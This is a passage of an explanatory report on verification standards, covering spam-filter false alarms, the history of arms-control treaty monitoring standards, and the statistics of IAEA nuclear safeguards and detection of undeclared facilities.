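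For this reason, false alarms tend to cluster. The 500,000 misfiled messages in the example could be one message from each of 500,000 senders, or every message sent that day by 100 companies that send 5,000 each. The average rate is 0.05% in both cases, but in the second case 100 companies have lost contact with their customers.

Such a company has few ways to appeal. It can submit a support request, but Yahoo has no list of approved senders whose mail always gets through. According to an older Microsoft post, even Microsoft's own teams have to file a ticket. Google accepts requests for help with delivery only from bulk senders who meet all its requirements, including the complaint limit, so a sender who exceeds the limit by chance has to wait to ask for help.

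In a comment under *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's announcement of its 2025 authentication rules, one sender wrote that Outlook.com had been rejecting its mail since the previous Monday even though the mail passed authentication checks, and called the problem "business-critical". Another user replied that the domain names might not match, so the sender may have been at fault. In another comment, the maker of a billing program, which sends 6,000 to 10,000 messages a day, asked whether it had to offer an unsubscribe link, since Colombian law requires the messages.

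A single error can also seriously harm the recipient. If a court emails a hearing date and the message goes to the junk folder, the recipient may miss the hearing and lose the case. Yahoo lets senders contact it in advance if they expect trouble with a large mailing or a "legal notification". It may then adjust the sender's reputation, but it does not guarantee inbox delivery. At a false-alarm probability of 0.05%, a court that emails 10,000 notices a year would lose about five. The court could catch most of these by asking each recipient to confirm receipt and mailing a paper copy to anyone who does not reply.

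## What must treaty monitoring detect, and how soon?

Since the 1970s, US officials have judged arms-control treaties by whether monitoring would reveal a violation large enough to threaten the country's security, early enough for the country to respond before the violator benefits. This standard allows small breaches to go undetected, whereas Visa's limits count frauds of any size. Officials and analysts have argued ever since about how large a breach can be before it matters, and whether small breaches are harmless at all.

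### Evidence and judgment

Monitoring means collecting the evidence used in verification, which is the judgment of whether a state is complying with a treaty. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes the steps. The treaty text defines what each side may do. Inspectors collect data on the ground, and satellites, radars and listening equipment collect it from outside the country. Diplomats call this equipment national technical means. Analysts compare the sources to build a picture of the other side's forces, though the picture always has gaps. Political leaders then decide whether it shows compliance. If they think it doesn't, they can ask for an explanation, change their own forces or leave the treaty.

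Woolf calls the leaders' decision essentially political, because the evidence rarely settles the matter. Krass (1985) makes the same point with a model of mobile missiles in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Suppose a treaty allows a state 100 launchers, which move among 1,000 shelters, and the state must open 50 randomly chosen shelters for satellites to photograph. If the state is complying, the photographs should show about five launchers. If it has 50 extra, they should show seven or eight. A count of six is almost equally likely in both cases, so a government that sees six can go on suspecting cheating if it already did, or feel reassured if it expected compliance.

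### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations negotiated limits on long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if the United States was highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset it. A militarily significant violation is one that would change the other party's security if it went unanswered. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to affect the military balance would be detected in time.

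Reagan's officials considered this too weak. They believed the Soviet Union had broken some treaty provisions without gaining any military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored such breaches. Their new standard, "effective" verification, therefore also covered violations that needed only a political response. Eugene Rostow, the first head of Reagan's arms-control agency, also wanted treaties to limit ambiguous situations.

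The best-known definition of the new standard still focuses on military significance. Paul Nitze gave it while negotiating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes him as saying that the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of meeting this standard. James Baker, secretary of state during the later negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), added that monitoring should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

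Woolf finds that the two standards looked quite similar in practice, and Krass regarded the change of word as little more than a symbolic break with earlier presidents. The monitoring changed much more. The SALT agreements relied on national technical means, while the INF Treaty added on-site inspections, detailed data exchanges and permanent monitoring outside one missile assembly plant in each country. Gleason (2024) points out that US policy still does not require foolproof verification.

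### Size, time and confidence

Nitze's definition depends on four quantities: the size of a significant violation, the time monitoring takes to detect it, the time a response takes, and the confidence required. The first three are linked. Let S be the size at which a violation becomes significant, r the rate at which the violator adds to it, and R the time needed to respond. The violation becomes significant after a time S / r, so detection is timely only if it happens within

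S / r − R.

Suppose 300 warheads above a treaty limit would be significant, and a response takes four months. The table shows how long the verifier has to detect the violation, and the detection probability each monthly check needs to give a 90% chance of detection in that time. It assumes the checks are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Warheads added per month | Months until significant | Months available for detection | Detection probability needed per check |
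|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 8 | 25% |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 32% |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 68% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 90% |

Doubling the violator's speed from 25 to 50 warheads a month cuts the time available to detect the violation by three-quarters. At 75 a month, no time is left, and the verifier would have to detect the preparations instead.

Public estimates of these quantities exist for a few treaties. *The Verification Issue* (1987), a paper by Derek Leebaert for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, estimates that chemical weapons would need about 500 tons of agent to be militarily significant in Europe. Measurement error can also limit how small a violation a verifier can prove. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but according to Leebaert, US estimates of Soviet tests were accurate only to within a factor of two. The United States could therefore be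 sure of a violation only at about 300 kilotons or more.

A treaty's wording can make a violation easier to recognise. Leebaert notes that under a total ban on a type of missile, a single missile proves a breach. If the treaty allowed 33, the parties could argue endlessly over whether an inspector had seen a permitted missile or the 34th.

Leebaert reports that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, went unnoticed for about 18 months because US intelligence was not looking for it there. Such a delay may be tolerable for a radar, which takes years to build, but it would be far more serious for warheads that a state can add to missiles it already has. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that Russia could rapidly add several hundred, and by some estimates up to a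 thousand. Schneider (2026) quotes her in *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of his papers for the National Institute for Public Policy. He also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States could raise its own force to 3,500 warheads for only $100 million, but would spend the money over several years, so even an inexpensive response can be slow.

### Breaches the standard lets through

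A state that adopts this standard accepts in advance that some small breaches will go undetected. Krass discusses a proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its supporters would have called it adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. A violator could then produce 1% of the stockpile each year, about 1 tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, without much fear of detection.

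This threshold seems militarily cautious, since an extra 1% a year would hardly upset the balance between two very large arsenals. But Krass estimates that the material could make at least 1,000 weapons a year. That estimate looks too high, because it allows only about 1 kg of plutonium per weapon, but even 200 weapons a year would be hard to defend in public. Brown himself said that a president who called such a ban adequately verified would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. A breach that is too small to matter militarily can therefore still destroy political support for a treaty.

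The tolerance also depends on how dangerous the other side seems. In 2002 the Bush administration signed a treaty with Russia that limited deployed warheads but had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it and that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to Russia. On that view, almost no Russian violation would have been militarily significant.

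### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and says that neither came from a technical expert. Every extra inspection also gave the visitors another opportunity to spy.

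A calculation with assumed numbers shows why seismology could not settle the dispute. Suppose 50 tremors a year remain unexplained and five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site. Three inspections then have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. Better seismographs would raise these chances by leaving fewer tremors unexplained, but someone would still have to decide what chance of detection was high enough.

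Krass describes two ways to decide how likely detection must be. A government that wants to be sure of catching a violator might demand a 90% chance, which would take 18 inspections in the example with five tests. A government that only wants to deter a violator might accept 30%, which three inspections almost provide. Krass sees no objective way to choose between the two, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what a violator would gain by succeeding.

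Arms-control scholar Nancy Gallagher made this point more generally in work that includes a 1997 article, *The Politics of Verification: Why "How Much?" Is Not Enough*. She argues that technical evidence limits which standard governments can choose but does not settle the choice. In the 1963 case, seismologists could rule out the claim that instruments alone would identify every test, but they could not show that seven inspections were enough or that three were too few.

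Gallagher's book follows the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to a summary on the bookseller Mighty Ape's site, she found that US policy rested on assumptions about verification that shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Negotiators therefore had to build coalitions at home as well as reach a compromise abroad. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, similarly says people disagree over whether a treaty is verifiable because they make different assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the chances of responding.

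The treaty signed later in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The obstacles to a complete ban included the gap of four inspections and disagreements about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

A government may also demand more verification to avoid an agreement. Krass cites Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in the first SALT talks, who wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this condition. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, found that technical arguments also served political ends in the talks on nuclear testing from 1982 to 1990.

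### The case against tolerating small breaches

Critics of the significance test argue that even a small violation can be a serious problem, partly because it shows how a government regards its promises. A state that breaks a minor rule may be testing whether the other side will object, and if nobody does, it may try something larger. Schneider wrote that if Russia got away with violating the INF Treaty, its other violations would probably increase.

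Small breaches can also accumulate. Schneider suggests that Russia could have built a hidden force by leaving five or ten mobile missiles a year out of its production reports. After ten years it would have 50 to 100. He thinks this might explain why a Russian general claimed to have 400 intercontinental missiles on duty when Russia's treaty declarations left room for about 300. The general's round number is weak evidence, and many of Schneider's other claims rest on Russian press reports of how many warheads a missile can carry, which may exceed the number it actually carries. But a verifier who dismissed each year's addition as too small to matter could miss a significant total.

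The critics' best evidence concerns what happens after detection. Brown's "double bind" works only if the violator expects a response, and Leebaert argued in 1987 that experience had disproved that expectation. The United States had detected the Krasnoyarsk radar and what it considered a forbidden new missile, the SS-25. It raised such violations in the two countries' joint commission for complaints, with minimal results. Leebaert concluded that Moscow had suffered almost no political or military penalty. Woolf reports that many analysts of the time opposed treaties because they expected the United States to lack either the weapons or the political will to respond, however good its monitoring was.

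In a later example, under the INF Treaty, the Obama administration began to raise Russia's tests of a banned cruise missile with senior Russian officials in May 2013, but the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. In the warhead example above, a six-year response would leave no time for detection at any of the speeds in the table.

Schneider's counterexample is Reagan, who stopped observing the SALT limits in response to Soviet violations. Schneider believes this very likely helped bring about the INF and START treaties. That is possible, but Mikhail Gorbachev came to power at about the same time and changed Soviet policy in many other ways, so the sequence of events alone is not strong evidence.

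### Why defenders keep the significance test

Krass replies that a verifier who insists on catching every small violation needs more sensitive monitoring, which inevitably produces more false alarms. In the scoring system from the first section, the verifier would have to lower the threshold from 2.4 to about 1.4 to detect a breach that scores 1 as reliably as one that scores 2. A complying state would then face about one false alarm a year instead of one every ten years, and each could lead another government to accuse it of a violation.

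Krass also questions the comparison between a treaty and a contract, which advocates of strict enforcement often make. Under US law, someone who alleges a breach of contract has to prove it, but Krass observes that many of these advocates presumed Soviet guilt and treated suspicion as a kind of proof. Some critics went as far as demanding evidence that no violation was taking place. No monitoring system can provide that, because some cheating could remain hidden however much evidence of compliance the system collects.

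Another defence is that the alternative to an imperfect treaty is usually no treaty. A senator who disliked the word "adequately" asked Brown whether his wife would be satisfied to hear that he had been adequately faithful. Brown answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Without a treaty limit, the other side could build openly what it might otherwise have to build slowly and in secret.

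These replies best answer the objection that small violations add up, because a verifier can apply the threshold to the total over many years, as the proposed ban on weapons material did, and can look for patterns, as Baker wanted. They are weaker against the objection that a small violation may be evidence of bad intent. Such a violation may justify closer monitoring and a lower threshold for suspicion, even if it does no military harm itself.

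The standard's defenders have no good reply to the criticism that governments fail to respond to violations, but more sensitive monitoring would not fix that. A government that takes six years to act on a known violation gains little from finding smaller ones. The standard would be more realistic if its response time included the months or years leaders spend deciding what to do.

Krass concedes that the significance test may involve some risk. He prefers it because it directs public debate to the military value of a violation, and because it is less sensitive to the political climate than stricter tests are. He concludes in the same SIPRI study that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that negotiators have to decide this for each agreement.

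### After New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026. Its monitoring had stopped working properly years earlier. US inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia declared the treaty suspended in 2023.

According to Schneider, the State Department reported in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in the previous few years. His summary does not give how large these breaches were or how long they lasted, so it does not show whether they were militarily significant. He argues that satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so without inspections the verifier has no reliable way to check the number.

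No treaty now limits the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States or Russia may deploy, and the INF Treaty's ban on shorter-range missiles has also ended. Some older agreements remain in force, including the 1963 ban on tests above ground and under water and the 150-kiloton cap on underground tests. Both countries still have satellites and other national technical means, which they would use with or without a treaty. The inspections, data exchanges and notifications that New START required have lapsed. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, warns that while arms control is stalled, future negotiators may also lack the skills to design such arrangements.

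In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for one more year, but said nothing about restoring inspections. Donald Trump decided against extending the treaty and called for a new one. Schneider wrote in June 2026 that the United States still appeared to be keeping to the old limits.

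## How do nuclear inspectors put numbers on the standard?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the amount of nuclear material a state would need for one bomb. Guidelines from the 1970s call for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of that amount, and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Inspectors can meet these figures when they check sealed cans or fuel assemblies, but not by measurement alone at a large plant that handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Nobody has found a reliable way to calculate these probabilities for a site that a state has kept secret.

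### Four numbers for one sentence

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The objective in the standard agreement is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The wording resembles the effective-verification standard for arms control, and it does not define "timely" or "significant".

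The IAEA asked a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to put numbers on the standard, and in 1977 the panel proposed values for four quantities (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA explained them in a 1983 booklet for general readers, *IAEA Safeguards*, and its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* gives the current versions.

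| Quantity | Goals set in 1977, as explained in 1983 | 2022 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The same |
| Detection time | Roughly the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts: 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 months for spent fuel, about a year for low-enriched uranium | Similar conversion times, but planners estimate the time available for each route to a bomb |
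| Detection probability | 90–95% | Usual sampling levels of 20%, 50% and 90% |
| False-alarm probability | Below 5% | "Very small", for example 1% |

None of these numbers is legally binding. A state's agreement obliges it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors, but the 1983 booklet calls the four values guidelines, and the glossary has no legal status. The IAEA also pointed out that the values rest partly on policy, not on physics alone.

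Planners adapt the goals to each facility. At a typical research reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies and try to detect even one missing, although each assembly holds at most 400 g of highly enriched uranium. At a few plants that made low-enriched fuel, measurement errors forced the IAEA to accept a goal of up to five significant quantities. The agency now sets performance targets in an internal plan for each state, so targets may differ between states with similar plants.

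### How much, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly enough material for one bomb. It includes what a state would lose in manufacturing, so it is larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The amount is higher for less concentrated material, at 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Cochran thinks the significant quantities for weapons-usable material are too high. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimates that a state with little technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one from 3 kg. A one-kiloton bomb might need only 1 kg. The Council proposed cutting the significant quantities to about an eighth of their current values. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that highly sophisticated designs need less material, but it associated such designs with states that already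 had nuclear weapons. The right quantity therefore depends on how skilled a bomb-maker inspectors should plan for. An AI treaty with a similar threshold would raise the same question about the skill of a violator.

The conversion times assume that the state has prepared everything else: its workshops are ready, and it has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Cochran checked the shortest estimate, the IAEA's 7 to 10 days, against the Hiroshima bomb. He calculated from shipping records that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less, which fits the estimate.

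Cochran was less satisfied with the goals for detection time. An earlier edition of the glossary allowed one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state that already had the material in metal form could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Cochran argued that even detection within ten days would not leave enough time for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. In the terms of the previous section, the response takes longer than the violation takes to become significant.

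More frequent inventories would not solve this. For a full inventory, the operator has to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and measure everything, which often takes more than ten days. A plant that took inventory every ten days would produce nothing. The 1983 booklet put the practical maximum at four inventories a year and noted that most operators resisted more than one or two. Between inventories, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and partial checks.

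The IAEA also thought a sudden diversion unlikely, because the state would know that the next inventory would reveal it and could instead withdraw from the treaty legally on three months' notice. This argument is reasonable for a patient government, but less reassuring if the government expects to need only ten days.

### Checking a sample of items

Detection probability is easiest to calculate when the material is stored in separate items. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each declared to contain 0.8 kg of plutonium. To divert 8 kg, a state would have to empty ten of them, perhaps refilling them with something of the same weight. The inspector wants to open enough cans to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those ten.

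If the inspector checks n of the N cans at random, each fake escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N. All d fakes escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)).

With N = 100, d = 10 and b = 0.1, n is 20.6, which the inspector rounds up to 21. The formula slightly overestimates the sample needed, since an exact calculation shows that 20 cans would be just enough.

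The sample size depends heavily on how many items the state must falsify. If each can holds more plutonium, the state needs to empty fewer cans, and the inspector must open more to find an emptied one.

| Plutonium per can | Cans the state must empty | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

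A state could also take 80 g from each of the 100 cans. Any can the inspector picked would then be short, but a quick radiation test would probably miss a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore divide their sample between fast checks for empty cans and slower, more precise measurements for small shortfalls.

The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a fake always recognises it. If the instrument recognises only half of the fakes, a sample of 21 gives about a 67% chance of detection in the first example, instead of 90%. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), by researchers at the IAEA and several US institutions, tested assumptions like this one. The researchers measured reactor fuel elements as plates were removed, then used the instrument's actual performance in a simulation. When they also dropped the usual assumption that a state removes the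 same amount from every falsified item, the effectiveness of checks for partial shortfalls became much harder to summarise.

### Measuring material that flows

Sampling works less well at a plant that dissolves spent fuel and extracts its plutonium, a process known as reprocessing. The plutonium moves through tanks and pipes, so inspectors compare totals instead of counting items. For each period they calculate

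material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for, enough for five bombs. Someone may have diverted it, but plutonium also sticks to the inside of equipment and ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and every measurement has some error.

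The IAEA expects the uncertainty in such a balance to be about 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For 8,000 kg, that is a standard deviation of 80 kg. A shortfall of 40 kg is half a standard deviation, so inspectors would have no statistical reason to suspect anything.

We can use the bell curves from the first section to find the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect. With no diversion, the measured shortfall varies around zero. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors must set their threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For a 90% chance that a real loss triggers an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by 1.282 standard deviations. The smallest reliably detectable loss is therefore 2.93 standard deviations, or about 234 kg, which is 29 significant quantities.

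A state that took one significant quantity (8 kg) would shift the balance by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so the test would provide almost no evidence. To detect that loss with 90% probability, inspectors would need to measure the balance about 30 times more accurately.

Inspectors could detect smaller losses if they accepted more error, but the smallest loss they could detect would still be far too large. The next table shows this for the same plant, using the IAEA's usual detection levels for samples.

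| False-alarm probability | Loss detected with 20% probability | With 50% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 kg (8 significant quantities) | 132 kg (16) | 234 kg (29) |
| 1% | 119 kg (15) | 186 kg (23) | 289 kg (36) |

Inspectors can detect smaller losses at smaller plants. At a plant that handles 800 kg a year with the same relative error, the standard deviation is 8 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 23 kg, or three significant quantities.

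### What the critics conclude

In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) centre their criticism on this calculation. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, they estimate that the smallest loss inspectors could detect is 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, at a 95% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability. They object that when the IAEA could not reach its original goal at such plants, it adopted a looser one based on what its instruments could measure.

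Kuperman and colleagues write that when a balance shows material missing, inspectors who report a possible diversion may be accusing an innocent state. If the inspectors wait until they are sure, they may miss the deadline for timely detection, because finding plutonium stuck in the equipment can require operators to dismantle it. Experience also suggests, they write, that operators who face many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the system.

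Their evidence that accuracy has not improved is less convincing. They note that the expected error was 1% in both 1990 and 2001, and the 2022 glossary gives the same figure. But the IAEA set that benchmark in the 1970s from experience at working plants, and it updates its targets for individual measurements separately, so a modern plant may do better than 1%. Even at half the error, the detectable loss would be 117 kg, or about 15 significant quantities.

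Cochran estimated that a state could exploit the same weakness to divert one significant quantity undetected in about a month if it had a large declared reprocessing plant, or in a year if it had a pilot plant.

Roberts (2012) questioned whether the goals measure the right thing in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*. He found that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the agency appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals while the work went on. It detected the violation in only one case, North Korea. An agency can therefore inspect every declared site on schedule and still miss a weapons programme.

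Resources are a further limit. In 1981 the IAEA carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states. According to Roberts, the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, but inspection days barely changed. Outsiders also have less information about performance than they once did. The Washington research institute FDD (2017) found that the agency's safeguards report for 2015 gave no information on whether inspectors had met their goals.

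These criticisms come from a fairly small circle. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which campaigns for stricter controls on nuclear technology, commissioned Roberts's study, helped fund the paper by Kuperman and colleagues, and co-hosted the conference where Cochran spoke. But anyone can check the central calculation with the IAEA's own figures. The agency conceded much of it in 1983, when it called the situation at bulk plants "obviously not entirely satisfactory".

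### How the agency answers

The IAEA's first answer, given in 1983, was that the 5% false-alarm figure only helps inspectors decide how many samples to take. When a check suggests that something is missing, inspectors investigate before anyone accuses the state, so the final rate of wrong accusations is far lower than 5%. Inspectors found numerous anomalies every year, and most turned out to be minor problems such as printing errors or faulty instruments. This investigation is the second check described in the first section, and it works as long as the state cooperates and inspectors can find the cause.

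To reduce missed diversions, the agency relies on containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. If a seal on a tank is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras over a pond of spent fuel can show whether anyone has moved an assembly. These measures help most with material that stays in one place. Kuperman and colleagues point out that much of a reprocessing plant is pipes, valves and pumps that no camera or seal can cover. The IAEA said in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much surveillance adds to the detection probability, so it could not give an overall figure for a plant that used both measurements and surveillance.

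Another answer is near-real-time accounting, in which inspectors calculate balances every week or so from instruments installed in the plant. If the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year runs for 50 weeks, it handles 160 kg a week, and a 1% error is only 1.6 kg. Leaving aside errors in measuring the material inside the equipment, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of 4.7 kg, well below a significant quantity, with 90% probability.

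But if inspectors ran 50 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest plant would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To bring that down to 5%, inspectors would have to cut the chance per test to about 0.1%. The smallest loss they could detect would then rise to about 7 kg, just under the 8 kg they need to be able to detect.

Slow diversion is harder to catch. A state that removed 160 g a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each removal would be only a tenth of the standard deviation of a weekly balance. Inspectors can add up the weekly balances, and if the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out. The standard deviation for the year is then about 11 kg, and the detectable loss is 33 kg, or about four significant quantities. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong by the same amount every week, the errors add up instead, and the detectable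 loss is 234 kg again.

Kuperman and colleagues noted that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly accounting would also require instruments that measure plutonium in place while the plant is running. They doubted that these instruments were accurate enough to deliver the full benefit.

The agency's broadest answer is to evaluate the state as a whole. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear work in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to look at every plausible way a state could get material for a bomb. A state that diverts low-enriched uranium must still enrich it further or use it in a reactor to produce plutonium, and each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. The Additional Protocol, an agreement introduced in 1997, also gives the agency more information and wider access. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared material anywhere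 in the state, it may reduce its checks at some declared plants.

Kuperman and colleagues accept the search for secret sites but object to reducing checks in exchange. The trade is safe only if the agency can find any hidden plant that would process the diverted material, and if the state cannot send that material to another country. The objection is strong, because the agency can calculate how likely the checks are to detect diversion but not how likely the search is to find a secret site.

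### Sites that nobody has declared

The methods for declared material all start from a list. The sampling formula needs the number of items, and the material balance needs the plant's records. A secret enrichment plant has no declared items or records, so an inspector could check all 100 cans in the declared store and still have no chance of finding it.

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, explains why analysts had long considered it impossible to calculate the chance of detecting a secret plant. The plant could be anywhere in the country, and evidence of secret imports could turn up anywhere in the world. Analysts are not even certain which signs to look for. But the agency must divide its budget between declared plants and the search for hidden ones, and without some estimate of how likely the search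 is to succeed, it has no clear way to justify the split.

Listner and colleagues want to use the estimate in a model that treats safeguards as a game between a state and an inspectorate. The state chooses between complying and following one of several routes to a bomb. If a route has two steps and detection at one is independent of detection at the other, the chance of escaping detection is the product of the chances of escaping it at each step. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting a diversion from a declared plant and a 50% chance of detecting the secret plant that would process the material. The state's chance of escaping detection is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the inspectors' chance of detecting it is 60%.

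The model also shows how much detection is enough to deter. Let G be the state's gain from an undetected bomb programme, B its loss if inspectors catch it, and p the detection probability. If there are no false alarms, cheating has a positive expected value only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × B, so inspectors deter it when

p > G / (G + B).

If a state's loss from being caught is nine times its gain from cheating undetected, a detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. If the two are equal, inspectors need more than 50%. False alarms raise the requirement because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose gain and loss are equal, and a complying state has a 20% chance of a false accusation that harms it half as much as being caught would. Inspectors then need a detection probability above 55%.

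To apply this to secret sites, Listner and colleagues propose four ways of estimating the detection probability, and they find a weakness in each.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Assume 90% detection, as at declared plants, if the agency uses every available measure, and 45% if it uses half of them | Almost impossible to validate |
| Bayesian | Calculate how likely a secret programme is, given the signs that analysts have found | Needs a starting probability that the state is cheating |
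| Historical | Count how many past violations inspectors caught and missed | Very few cases |
| Process | Estimate the error at each stage of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, and combine them | Still needs an error rate for every stage |

The Bayesian method is politically as well as technically difficult. The IAEA must not discriminate between states, so it would have to give them all the same starting probability. Listner and colleagues admit that this hardly reflects reality.

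Roberts's four cases show how limited the historical method is. One detection in four suggests a detection probability of 25%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The cases are also not a random sample, since a secret programme can be counted only if someone eventually discovers it.

The process method is more useful for finding weak points than for producing a final figure. If each of the five stages has a 10% chance of losing the relevant evidence, the chance of a miss is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. An analyst could use this calculation to see which stage most needs improvement, even if the 10% is a guess.

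The IAEA appears to have taken a more modest approach. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, reports that agency presentations pointed to targets based on how often staff do particular analyses and, where possible, visits. The paper uses fictional states with different nuclear capabilities to show how planners might choose the frequency and depth of this work.

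A target of this kind measures effort, so staff can tell whether they have met it. To turn it into a detection probability, they also need to know how long the evidence stays visible and how likely an analyst is to recognise it. Suppose the signs of a secret plant stay visible for three months, and an analyst who looks during that time has a 50% chance of recognising them. One review a year, at a random time, would then have a 12.5% chance of finding the plant, and a review every three months would have a 50% chance. For a real secret plant, both the duration and the chance of recognition would be guesses.

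## What have false accusations and missed violations cost?

The most damaging error on record is the false accusation in 2002 and 2003 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. It did so much damage because the United States and its allies used it to justify an invasion. Other false accusations led to angry denials and may have delayed a ban on nuclear tests, but they did not end the agreements concerned. Violations that governments missed, or acted on slowly, have so far done less damage than the Iraq war, partly because of luck.

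### Half a correction

The United States and the Soviet Union began observing their 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in 1976. Almost at once, the US Air Force unit that monitors foreign tests reported Soviet explosions well above the limit. Van Der Vink and Paine attribute these readings to poor calibration. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth, using a formula based on tests of known size. The US formula came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the formula overestimated the explosions there. American scientists had seen a similar effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska.

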